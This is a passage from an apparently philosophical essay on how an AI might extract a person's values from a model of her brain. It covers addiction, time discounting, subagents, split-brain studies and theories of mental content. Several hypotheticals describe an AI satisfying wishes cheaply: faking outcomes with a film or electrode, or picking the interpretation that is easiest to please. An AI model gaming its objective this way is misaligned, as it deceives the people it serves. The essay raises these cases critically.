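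The theory explains overeating as an error. The animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive, and very tasty food can make the estimate too high. A helper could treat this as a false belief and leave the setpoint alone. Addiction is harder to treat as a false belief. In a 2017 paper on cocaine, Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues proposed that each dose brings quick relief while long use slowly shifts the setpoint. If Mara's values are her present setpoints, they now include nicotine. To exclude it, a helper would have to use the setpoints she had before she smoked, and would then need a reason not to undo every other change since her youth.

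Keramati and Gutkin's variables are bodily, and it is not obvious which of them would account for Mara's Sunday soup. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argued in 2019 for a broader version, in which animals track their current and desired states on several dimensions and value whatever brings the two closer together. Quitting and relief from craving could then both be goals of Mara's, and her addiction would be a conflict between them.

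*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (2016) traces how much a goal matters to two sources. Some of a goal's value is calculated from the higher goals it serves, and some is simply felt. Quitting gets much of its value from health and money, while a cigarette's value is mostly felt. A helper who counted only calculated value would favor quitting, but the calculation has to end at something Mara simply cares about.

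Robinson and Berridge argue that drugs can sensitise the brain systems that turn cues into wants, so an addict may crave a drug while knowing it will be unpleasant. Their view of addiction separates wanting from both liking and learning, whereas on the usual view today's craving reflects how rewarding the drug was in the past. If they are right, the strength of Mara's craving is poor evidence that she enjoys smoking or ever did.

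### A policy this week, a learning rule over forty years

Whether the preference for short descriptions favours the policy or the learning process depends on how long we observe the person. In an invented example, Mara's policy takes 200 bits to describe and changes slowly, so a fixed description needs 50 bits of corrections for every year it covers. Describing her reward signals and learning rule takes another 1,000 bits, but someone who has them, her starting policy and a record of what happened to her can work out how the policy changes. Both descriptions leave the same amount of her behaviour unexplained.

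| Period observed | Policy with corrections | Starting policy plus learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| one week | 201 | 1,200 |
| 5 years | 450 | 1,200 |
| 20 years | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 40 years | 2,200 | 1,200 |

If the policy needs c bits of corrections a year and the learning rule takes R bits, the learning rule gives the shorter description once the records cover more than R/c years. An AI that watched Mara for a week would conclude that she runs a fixed policy of smoking after lunch, while one with records of her whole life would conclude that she is a learner who happens to smoke at the moment. If a teenager's policy needed 200 bits of corrections a year, the learning rule would give the shorter description after five years, compared with 20 for Mara, so ten years of records could favour a learning rule for the teenager and a fixed policy for Mara.

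The answer also depends on how many people the records cover. If 1,000 people share a learning rule, an AI needs to describe it only once, and including it shortens the total description after about a week of records. But people may not share one, since Byrnes thinks the strengths of innate drives vary a good deal from person to person. And if the records covered thousands of generations, the shortest description might include the natural selection that produced the drives, which would bring back Christiano's worry about reproductive success.

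Interventions reduce the dependence on time. One day without salt revealed something about the rats that years of ordinary observation would have missed. Ku's causal test goes further by covering every possible brain state, including states with different connections between cells. A fixed policy can't match all of them, so the test favours an algorithm whose policy can change. That algorithm still contains both Mara's current estimates and the rule that updates them, so someone has to decide which of the two is her utility function.

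### Freezing the values or following them

The remaining option is to use the values Mara would have after further learning, as Ku does by simulating many possible continuations of a person. Byrnes doubts that such learning has a definite result. Mathematical axioms fix what follows from them, but a person who comes to like a certain way of thinking during moral reflection then uses it for the next step, so the order of the steps may affect the views they end up with. They might also keep returning to earlier views without settling.

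Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes a dilemma for designers of AI systems that learn their desires. If the system keeps updating its reactions from new reward signals, it will eventually reach situations where those signals no longer match what the designers meant by them. If the updating stops, the old reactions gradually lose their meaning as the system's understanding of the world changes. Locking in values poses a similar dilemma, because it prevents moral growth, but without it no one can predict what the system will want. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant but leans towards continued updating, partly because that is what already happens with people.

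An AI that extracted Mara's values would face much the same choice. If it read them only once, while she was smoking, it might still be buying her cigarettes ten years after she quit. If it kept reading them, anyone who could change what she finds rewarding, including a tobacco company or the AI itself, could change what the AI does on her behalf.

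## Does a brain contain one agent or several?

An AI that reads Mara's values, whether once or continually, assumes she has one set of values at a time, but she wants a cigarette and also wants to quit. An AI could describe her as one agent with an untidy utility function, or as two agents who share a brain and disagree. Her case differs from Shagrir's engineered system, where one set of wires had two descriptions, because her two wishes may depend on different brain processes.

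### Ten dollars today or eleven tomorrow

Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. If they could choose again when the year was up, they would switch to the $10. Under the standard economic theory, nobody would switch, because each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Kalenscher and Pennartz (2008) review systematic violations of this theory.

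Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fits the switch from preferring $10 today over $11 tomorrow to preferring the $11 when both rewards are a year further away. In this formula, a reward of u is worth u if it arrives now and βδᵗu if it arrives in t days, where β and δ are at most 1. If β is 0.9 and δ is 1, $11 tomorrow is worth $9.90 today, which is less than $10. When both rewards are a year further away, β reduces both, so the $11 is worth $9.90 and the $10 is worth $9.

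In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed that β and δ reflect two systems in the brain. They scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Others, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were equally active whatever the delay. When people could have money that day but chose to wait, the second set of regions was more active than the first.

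However, people also value money today more than money later, so the first group of regions might simply respond to value. McClure and colleagues tried to remove this effect by assuming a constant discount rate of 7.5 percent a week. In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher instead estimated a separate rate for each of ten subjects from that person's own choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value each person placed on delayed money. McClure's group had assigned all three regions to the impatient system.

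Later work mostly favours a single valuation signal. According to *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), which pooled many brain-scanning experiments, impatient choices and subjective value involve largely the same regions, and no region was consistently linked to patient choices. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* (2015) cites evidence from food choices that one region combines information about health and taste.

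But a single signal doesn't show that there is a single agent, because the signal could carry the result of a bargain between two. Separate regions don't show that there are two agents either, because one agent can have separate parts, like the pond animal's taste cell and drive cell.

### Bargaining with tomorrow's self

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that one valuation process can produce conflicting selves at different times. In his account, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a cigarette after lunch is worth 60 to Mara at that moment, and not having smoked is worth 100 to her the next day. After lunch, smoking is worth 60 and abstaining is worth 100/2 = 50, so she smokes. The day before, the cigarette was worth 60/2 = 30 and abstaining was worth 100/3, or about 33, so she planned not to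 smoke.

Today's Mara would like to smoke now and abstain from tomorrow onwards, but tomorrow's Mara will want the same for herself. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. Today's Mara can't force her later selves to abstain. But if she expects them to do whatever she does today, she is in effect choosing for several days at once:

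| Days that depend on today's choice | Value of smoking every day | Value of abstaining every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83 |
| 3 | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | 125 | 128 |

Once a smoker sees today's choice as deciding whether she smokes on at least four days, she abstains. Ainslie explains willpower this way, and also why people make rules for themselves and then look for exceptions. If she counts today as a special occasion, smoking today doesn't predict smoking tomorrow, and her bargain with her future selves no longer keeps her from smoking.

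Here a short description of one agent, with two rewards and one value of k, accounts for what looks like a conflict between two agents. An AI still has to decide when to ask Mara, because the evening before she prefers to abstain and at lunch she prefers to smoke, but it doesn't have to decide which of two agents is her.

### Refusing to trade in either direction

Arbital's pizza eater, whose preferences run in a circle, would keep trading one topping for another. Other people do the opposite and keep whatever they have. Suppose Mara contains two subagents, which are agents that make up a larger one. We can call them Quiet and Company after what they care about, and each can veto a move to a new flat. They score three flats as follows:

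| | Sea flat | Town flat | Town flat with a better kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Mara moves only if neither subagent's score falls, so Quiet vetoes moving from the sea to town, and Company vetoes moving from town to the sea. She isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would switch for a small improvement. A better kitchen in the town flat makes it more attractive to both subagents, but Quiet still vetoes leaving the sea for it.

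No single utility function over flats describes Mara's preferences. If "won't trade either way" meant equal utility, the sea flat would have the same utility as each town flat, so the two town flats would have equal utility. But Mara prefers the one with the better kitchen. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

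Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions. The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome x a probability p(x). It keeps the usual conditions on rational preference, such as transitivity, but drops the requirement that the person can compare every pair. There is then a set U of utility functions such that

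p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The person accepts a swap only if no function in the set gives the new option a lower expected utility than the old one. If the person can compare everything, one function is enough. For Mara, the set can consist of Quiet's scores and Company's. She would not swap the town flat for the sea, but she would swap it for a coin toss between the sea and the town flat with the better kitchen. The toss has an expected score of 2.5 for Quiet, up from 1, and 2 for Company, the same as before.

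The theorem doesn't determine how many subagents Mara has. If we added a third whose scores were the average of the other two, it would never veto a move that both of them accept, so she would behave exactly as before. Her choices can't be explained by a single utility function, but they are consistent with two or more subagents.

### Wentworth's argument and his change of mind

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used a similar idea to argue that people are better described as committees. The usual argument for describing something as a utility maximiser is that anything else wastes resources, as the pizza eater would by paying to go round in circles. Wentworth points out that someone who refuses to trade between two options in either direction never goes in circles. He shows that a committee whose members all have vetoes can represent any preferences that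 contain no circles, and that a finite committee is enough if the number of options is finite.

His main example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but has no utility function of its own. What it will buy depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on past trades. Human choices also seem to depend on the path a person has taken, so he suggests that people act roughly like committees too. He bets that an AI calculating a person's preferences from a complete scan of their connectome would find several optimisers negotiating with one another.

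Mara's smoking doesn't fit a committee with vetoes, because the part of her that wants to quit would have vetoed the cigarette. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about weakness of will, which looks more like a tug-of-war. Another commenter replied that unanimity may only be needed among the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision. That would make the model fit Mara's smoking, but an AI would then have to know how strong each subagent is in each situation.

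Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that vetoes waste nothing. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits the objection to his colleague Nate Soares. Suppose Quiet and Company don't yet know where Mara will live, and that in 100 equally likely cases she would end up by the sea in 50 and in the ordinary town flat in 50. Before finding out, they sign a contract under which Company will let her move to the sea in 10 of the town cases, and Quiet will let her move to the town flat with the better kitchen in 10 of the sea cases.

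| | Sea flat | Town flat | Better kitchen | Quiet's total | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| With the contract | 50 | 40 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

Both subagents gain from the contract. The general claim is that subagents with preferences like these have a reason to keep signing such contracts until together they act like a single utility maximiser. Evolution or learning could produce the same result in a brain without explicit contracts. If so, an AI that found two conflicting subagents in Mara would have found a brain in which this merging was incomplete.

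The post lists some of the argument's weak points. The argument requires the subagents to agree about which offers are likely, and to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Critics add that an agent that plans ahead can keep its incomplete preferences without ever choosing something predictably worse by its own standards, so it doesn't need a contract.

Other critics object to inferring subagents from incomplete preferences. A parent might refuse a large reward to go back in time and have a different child, even one who seemed just as good beforehand. If they had had the other child instead, they would also refuse to switch. A committee of subagents can reproduce this behaviour, but the simpler explanation is that parents love the children they have.

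### One centimetre of fibres

Surgeons sometimes control severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The result is the closest thing we have to a brain that contains two agents. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In the classic experiments, patients shown an object on the left said they had seen nothing, but could pick it out with their left hand.

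*Split brain* (Pinto et al., 2017), however, describes two patients who couldn't compare objects across the two sides of their visual field but could report that an object was there, and often what it was, anywhere in view. It made little difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. The paper concludes that the split-brain operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

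Results from newer patients support the older view. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut surgically and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, the experimenter touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient had to show the matching place on the same hand or on the other.

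| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT also passed the tests of vision and language. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients' brains and likewise found widespread coordination between the hemispheres when some fibres were left, and severe disruption only after a complete cut. There were few trials, and BT had had about six years to adapt, while the others had had less than three.

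Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes hints to the other through the body, for example with a slight eye movement, might explain Pinto's results. In an earlier review, *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the debate, concluded that the evidence couldn't settle whether these patients have one conscious agent or two. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options, signaling the choice by imagining the activity assigned to it, and reading each hemisphere's choice from a brain scan. Two independent agents choosing at random would match only about a quarter of the time.

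Even this test wouldn't show whether the hemispheres want different things, since two people with the same values can pick different numbers. The best-known evidence on that question is a case that Joseph LeDoux, Michael Gazzaniga and a colleague described in 1977. A teenage patient said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but when only his right hemisphere received the question, his left hand spelled out "automobile race". This is a single answer from a patient who was unusual in that his right hemisphere could spell.

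### Counting minds by logic

Lokhorst (1996), in *Counting the minds of split-brain patients*, tries to work out how many minds a patient has from beliefs alone. Suppose an experimenter shows a patient an apple on one side and a banana on the other. The patient's answers show a belief that there was an apple and a belief that there was a banana, but no belief that there were both. In the standard logic of belief, a person believes whatever is true in every situation they consider possible. If every such situation contains an apple and every one contains a banana, then every one contains both, so a single mind that follows this logic can't be in the patient's state.

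Lokhorst considers whether the patient has two coherent minds or one mind that fails to combine its beliefs. Both hypotheses fit the data, so he chooses the one that lets us infer more. If the patient has two minds and three beliefs, at least two of those beliefs must be in the same mind, which can combine them. The hypothesis of a single incoherent mind allows no such inference, so Lokhorst concludes that the patient has two minds. He thinks ordinary people have one mind because, given time, they can combine their beliefs.

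Pinto's interpretation, that there is one perceiver whose perceptions remain separate, is close to the hypothesis Lokhorst rejects. Lokhorst's rule also selects the bolder hypothesis, which may not be the true one. His argument doesn't carry over to values, because a person can want tea and want coffee without wanting them mixed.

### When are two agents the shorter description?

An AI that prefers short descriptions could compare the two accounts of Mara's flats directly. To describe her as one agent with a utility function, it can score each flat separately for each place she might be living, much as one account of the pizza eater scored each topping by the alternative. With n flats, that takes n² scores. Two subagents need only 2n scores and a rule about vetoes. If a score takes 8 bits and the rule takes 60:

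| Flats | One agent | Two subagents and a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 bits | 108 bits |
| 4 | 128 bits | 124 bits |
| 10 | 800 bits | 220 bits |

With four or more flats, the description with two subagents is shorter than the one with a single agent. But we can also describe Mara another way, as a single agent who cares about quiet and company and won't give up either for the other. This description contains the same 2n scores and the same rule as the one with two subagents. Description length can therefore show that Mara's brain uses two scales, but not that each scale belongs to a separate agent.

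If the two sides bargain with fixed weights, a weighted sum of their scores describes the outcome, so one ordinary utility function is enough. If the weights change with her nicotine level, describing her as one agent whose tastes depend on nicotine takes about as many bits as describing her as two agents whose bargaining power depends on it.

Separate beliefs make a bigger difference. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, cite earlier proofs that when people's beliefs differ as well as their tastes, no single expected-utility maximiser can in general respect everything they agree on. If two parts of Mara's brain had different credences and different utilities, there would be a reason for a method that rewards coherence, like Ku's, to count two agents. Mara's craving probably isn't a second agent, since she believes the same things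 about her lungs whether or not she wants to smoke. A split-brain patient might have two agents in one brain, at least in the laboratory.

### Who speaks for Mara, and how many votes she gets

If an AI did find two agents, it would need a rule for acting on behalf of both. It could act only when both would gain, but then it would leave Mara in whichever flat she already had, and the part of her that smokes could block any help with quitting. It could add up their utilities, but it would need weights. Weighting each part by how strongly it drives her behaviour would be a poor choice, because the AI would then give more help to a stronger addiction. Asking her to set the weights would favour whichever part controls speech, which in a split-brain patient is usually the left hemisphere.

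The number of agents matters even more when an AI combines the values of many people, as Ku does with a social welfare function. Suppose a village is choosing between a garden and a car park. A split-brain patient prefers the garden by 2 points, a neighbour prefers the car park by 3, and nobody else has a preference. The car park wins if the patient counts once, but the garden wins by 4 to 3 if each hemisphere counts as a person with the patient's preference. The patient's epilepsy surgery would then have changed the result. BT's case suggests that a centimetre of fibres could determine whether someone counts once or twice.

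Giving each hemisphere half a vote avoids this, but it is hard to defend if each hemisphere is a separate subject with as much at stake as anyone else. De Haan and colleagues mention that some philosophers think the number of agents in a split brain may not be a whole number, in which case a patient could have one and a half votes.

The theorem of Danan and colleagues covers groups in which each member may have a whole set of utility functions. If the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then under some technical conditions each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum with one function from each member's set. Mara therefore contributes one function to each sum, however many she has. But the theorem doesn't determine which of her functions to use or how much weight she gets. The group's preferences can also be complete when its members' are not, so the group could rank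 the sea flat above the town flat for Mara, even though she as a whole has no preference between them.

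## What do the variables in a brain's algorithm refer to?

Suppose an AI has chosen a level of description, drawn a boundary around Mara's brain, counted one agent inside it, and found that her algorithm gives a symbol S a utility of 1. It still can't help her, because S could stand for her neighbour eating well, the neighbour's thanks, or a warm feeling on Sunday afternoons. A utility function over uninterpreted symbols only ranks the symbols. A brain state's content is what it is about, and philosophers disagree about how brain states come to have content.

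### Building everything from sense data

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku first selects the decision algorithm, called the syntax of the brain's mental content, and then assigns meanings. The first meanings go to sense data, the most basic sensory states. Each refers to its own occurrence, so in the pond animal "sugar sensor on" means that the sugar sensor is on, whatever turned it on. Other contents combine sense data, either logically ("this taste and not that one") or causally ("the cause of this taste and that smell").

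Ku thinks an interpreter may take a variable in a brain to refer to something outside the brain, such as "the cause of this sensory state", only if that content explains the brain's dynamics and behaviour better than the plainer "this sensory state" does. It might do so, for example, because the brain reasons as the axioms of causal models require. Suppose Mara learns that an electrode is producing a taste of leeks on her tongue. The taste stays, but she stops believing that she is eating leeks. Her reaction makes sense if the belief was about the usual cause of the taste, but not if it was only about the taste.

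The pond animal can't do this. It approaches whether sugar or an electrode has switched its sensor on, so on Ku's account it refers only to its own sensors. That would mean a helper could give it everything it wants by permanently fitting the electrode.

A slightly cleverer animal might have a symbol for food that means "whatever usually turns the sugar sensor on". Having a low credence in food whenever the sensor comes on would then contradict the animal's own causal model, which Ku's demand for coherence forbids. So the theory of reference rules out the deluded animal, which hates food and is always wrong about where the food is, at least among creatures clever enough to think about food.

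Each utility function is initially written in the brain's own expressions, so Ku has to translate it into events in the world before combining people's values. Otherwise Mara's "this taste" and her neighbour's would look like the same thing, although they are events in different mouths.

### The thermostat and the wirehead

In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, Charlie Steiner objected that desires function partly outside the skull. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, opening or closing a switch. Suppose the switch closes below 20 degrees. If it runs a heater, the thermostat keeps a cold room near 20, but if it runs an air conditioner, the thermostat makes the room colder. The strip and switch are the same in both cases, so nobody could identify the goal by studying them alone, or tell whether two such thermostats were working together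 or against each other.

Steiner also imagined a new superintelligence whose conclusions about human values might depend on which humans it meets first, even though their brains are basically the same. If it first meets a wirehead, someone whose reward circuits receive direct stimulation, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first meets people in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

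Ku answered with a neo-descriptivist theory, on which a state refers to whatever fits a description in the brain. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning and have different intensions. An intension is roughly a function that gives a term's referent in each possible world. *Intensional Logic* traces the distinction between what a term means and what it denotes back to the Port-Royal Logic, and the word "intension" to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An intension doesn't depend on which world the brain is in, so Ku can use it to explain behaviour by processes inside the brain.

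Intensions describe the wirehead's case well but don't settle it. Suppose he and his ancestor both want "whatever usually causes this pleasure". The intension is the same, but it picks out food and children in the ancestor's world and electric current in the wirehead's. An AI that applied the description to his present circumstances would give him more current. It could instead apply the description to the circumstances in which he formed the wish, but that requires a further rule, which wouldn't help a man who had been wired since birth.

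The thermostat contains no description of what its switch does, so it has no intension for a goal either. Ku could fairly reply that this makes it a poor model of a person. Mara's brain contains expectations about what will happen if she makes soup, and every decision algorithm needs such expectations. A thermostat with a model of its own heater would have a goal, even if somebody connected it to an air conditioner instead.

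### Four people and four household objects

Descriptions built from structure face a much older objection. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argued that if we knew only the structure of the unperceived world and nothing of its qualities, as Bertrand Russell held, we would know almost nothing about it. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners are. In one of Newman's examples, four people form a ring in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers.

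A spoon, a leek, a candle and a shoe form a ring if we count the spoon as linked to the leek, the leek to the candle, the candle to the shoe, and the shoe to the spoon. If a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, there are 2^16 = 65,536 relations on four objects, including every pattern that such pairs can make. The claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure is therefore true of any world with the right number of things in it.

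Naming the relation doesn't help. Russell called it "causal continuity", as Newman reads him. If the name just means "whatever relation gives this structure", it adds nothing, and if we know more about the relation than that, we know something besides structure.

Suppose an AI described Mara's wish in purely structural terms, as a wish that something standing in one relation to her and another to soup should come to have a certain property. Any large enough heap of sand contains grains that stand in some such relations, so the AI could point to the sand and report that the wish had been granted.

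Ku's sense data are not pure structure, since each refers to a particular event, but fixing the reference of a few terms leaves most of the problem unsolved. In 1985, Demopoulos and Friedman revived Newman's objection and applied it to Ramsey sentences, which keep a theory's words for what people observe and replace every other term with "there is something that". According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), such a sentence is true exactly when the theory fits the observations and the world contains the right number of things.

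If everything in Mara's mind beyond her sense data were only structure, her wish that her neighbour eats well would amount to a wish for the matching experiences, provided the world contained enough things. An AI could then grant the wish by showing her a convincing film of the neighbour at dinner, which is not very different from wiring up her brain.

Some philosophers reject Newman's objection. Zahar (2004) argues in *Ramseyfication and structural realism* that it ignores the central role of observation in science. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations exist, so all we can learn is how many things there are. On the second, we know one definite structure, which is far from trivial, but we still don't know which objects occupy which places in it. That may be enough for a physicist, but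 Mara's wish is about this particular neighbour, not whoever occupies a similar place.

Causal structure could settle what the variables refer to. If "cause" in Mara's thoughts refers to real causation, a film doesn't fit the description "the person whose eating my soup causes her to thank me", because the projector causes the thanks, not the eating. Ku's program can check this because it takes a causal model of the world as input. Chalmers's strong conditionals exclude Putnam's rock in a similar way.

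But this works only if the brain's symbol for causing refers to causing. If the only evidence is that the symbol obeys the axioms of causal models, Newman's point about "causal continuity" applies again, because a contrived relation can obey the same axioms.

### When situations trade places

Putnam's permutation argument, from his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, raises a related doubt. Suppose Mara thinks, "My neighbour eats well." We can pair the neighbour with a lighthouse, then reinterpret "my neighbour" as referring to the lighthouse and "eats well" as referring to the property of being paired with something that eats well. The lighthouse has this property exactly when the neighbour eats well, so the reinterpreted thought is true in the same situations as the original. If we reinterpret every other symbol to match, knowing which of Mara's thoughts are true can't rule out that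 she is thinking about a lighthouse.

This does little harm by itself. A helper who only needs to know which situations Mara prefers gets the same answer either way. The trouble starts when whole situations trade places. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × u(w),

where the sum runs over the situations w that might result. If we move each credence together with its utility from w to some other situation, the sum has the same terms in a different order. Every choice is as rational as before and the credences still add up to 1, but the person now wants something else. Swapping "food" and "no food" in the pond animal turns the food-lover into the deluded animal.

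Sense data limit these trades. If "sugar sensor on" refers to its own occurrence, a situation with the sensor on can't trade places with one where it is off. The remaining trades are between situations that would never look or feel different to the person. Suppose the neighbour might eat the soup or secretly pour it away, and would thank Mara equally warmly either way. An interpretation on which Mara hopes the neighbour pours it away fits all her sensations and choices. Real causation excludes that interpretation, because eating and pouring have different effects whether or not Mara ever sees them, and only one set of effects matches the chain of causes in her algorithm. Sense data and causal structure together therefore answer most of both arguments, provided that the word "cause" already refers to real causation.

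### Natural contents and reasonable people

The philosopher David Lewis offered a reason to accept that premise. In 1983 he argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. Green, for example, is more natural than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards". On his view, if two interpretations fit equally well, the one with more natural contents is correct. A variable would then refer to causation rather than to a contrived relation that obeys the same axioms. The proposal resembles a preference for short descriptions in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties, so an AI would have to know which properties are natural.

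Lewis's wider theory, radical interpretation, attributes to a person the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of the physical facts about that person. The philosopher Robert Williams defends a version in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), on which the correct interpretation makes the person as reasonable as possible, given their experiences and actions. Being reasonable takes more than coherence. It is reasonable to treat sweetness as a sign of food and to want food when hungry, and the deluded animal does neither.

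The drawback of looking for reasonable desires is a bias towards ordinary ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud. An interpreter with this bias is more likely to conclude that he thinks mud cures something than that he simply wants it. An AI relying on that interpretation would try to correct a belief he doesn't hold instead of giving him the mud. This bias would harm people with unusual values the most.

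### What a frog is after

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan first developed in 1984, an internal state means whatever it has the natural function of indicating. Its history determines that function, usually through natural selection. The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue when certain cells respond to a passing fly, but will also snap at a small dark pellet. Since the cells' signal triggers the tongue strike, whatever it represents is the best candidate for what the frog wants. If the signal means "food", the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog got what it wanted.

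*Content is pragmatic* (Egan 2020) lists the answers that philosophers in this debate have given. Millikan chose "frog food", Kim Sterelny chose "fly", and Karen Neander chose "small dark moving thing". In later work on toads, Neander argued for "moving wormlike stimulus", because that is what the relevant cells in the toad's brain respond to.

Steiner's examples have clear answers if we look at history. The wirehead's reward circuits evolved because they tracked things like food, so his signals are inaccurate. A thermostat's designer takes the place of natural selection, so the thermostat is supposed to keep the room at 20 degrees even if an electrician has attached an air conditioner by mistake.

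In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea chooses "nutritious flying object" as the content of the frog's signal. He starts from a task function, an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions. The system must also have a background of natural selection, learning from feedback, contributing to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. Many things correlate with the frog's signal, but on Shea's account its content is the one that directly explains how the behaviour became established. Frogs that snapped survived because something nourishing was where the tongue landed. To explain their survival by the presence of a small black thing, we have to add that small black things were usually flies.

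Egan objects that a fly, a small dark moving thing and a nutritious flying object all cause a frog's cells to fire. Egan argues that all three relations are objective and the frog exploits them equally, so a preference for the explanation that needs fewer facts comes from the people explaining. Shea replies that his test concerns what caused the behaviour to persist, not how clear the explanation is. Volume often goes with mass, but only mass tips a weighing scale. Similarly, a fly's being black never kept a frog alive, and Shea seems right about that. He admits that the causes may not decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", a difference that would matter to someone who wanted to help the frog and had bred flies with no nourishment in them.

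A theory based on history has trouble with creatures that have no history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact copy of a person by chance. On standard teleosemantics, a swamp copy of Mara has no wishes, even when she asks for a towel. On Shea's account, she could acquire contents as she learns and survives. On Ku's, she has all of Mara's intensions from the first moment.

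Learning also causes difficulties. Shea developed his theory for states below the level of a person's beliefs and desires. If we extended it to Mara's Sunday soup, the outcome that established her habit might turn out to be the neighbour's thanks. The AI would then conclude that Mara wants to be thanked, even if she sincerely believes she cares about the neighbour's health.

### Content as a convenience

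Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, does not look for one right answer. She treats the physical states in the mechanism, which she calls vehicles, as real, but an everyday content such as "fly" as a gloss that researchers add to connect the mechanism with the ability they want to explain. Someone explaining the frog's role in its environment would probably choose "fly", and someone explaining how its visual system works might choose "small dark moving thing".

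| Account | What the frog is after | What a thermostat on the wrong machine is after |
|---|---|---|
| Ku | its own cells firing, unless it reasons about causes | nothing beyond its own strip |
| Lewis and Williams | food | a colder room, if anything |
| Millikan | frog food | a room at 20 degrees |
| Shea | a nutritious flying object | nothing, since it never keeps the room at 20 |
| Egan | whatever suits the explanation | whatever suits the explanation |

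Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's latest book, objects that if we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. Egan compares attributing a belief to measuring a temperature, where the number belongs to the scale and not to the object. Orlandi thinks choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than choosing which belief to attribute.

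The difference is even greater for someone trying to help the frog. Switching from "fly" to "small dark moving thing" changes what the helper feeds it, whereas switching to Fahrenheit doesn't change how anyone heats a room. On Egan's view, the helper's own purpose would determine the content, so an AI that wanted to please the frog with little effort could choose "small dark moving thing" and conclude that the frog likes pellets.

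### Content before computation

If Shagrir is right about the robot arm, content helps determine which function a system computes, so Egan can't treat content as a gloss without making the computation partly a gloss too. This is also a problem for Ku, whose program has to choose an algorithm before it has the contents that would identify the right one. Egan replies that ordinary causal facts are enough to determine what a system computes, which, if correct, would solve the problem for both.

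Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue from laboratory practice that researchers assign content early. Experimenters look for a neural signal that correlates with some variable, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take the signal to represent it. They then revise the signal, its content and its function together. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts this description but not their conclusion. A researcher may guess that certain visual cells represent edges, work out exactly what the cells respond to, and then correct the guess. Egan argues that helping to find the mechanism doesn't make the guess part of it.

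An AI with a complete causal model of a brain wouldn't need such guesses, so Mace and Roskies's point is no obstacle to Ku's method. Shagrir's point is an obstacle, because it concerns what makes an algorithm the right one, regardless of how anyone finds it. But Ku's two stages may be less separate than they look. The test for external reference picks the content that best explains the brain's dynamics, and Ku selects the algorithm partly by how well it explains the same dynamics. A program could therefore score an algorithm and its contents as a pair, and use the contents to break ties between algorithms.

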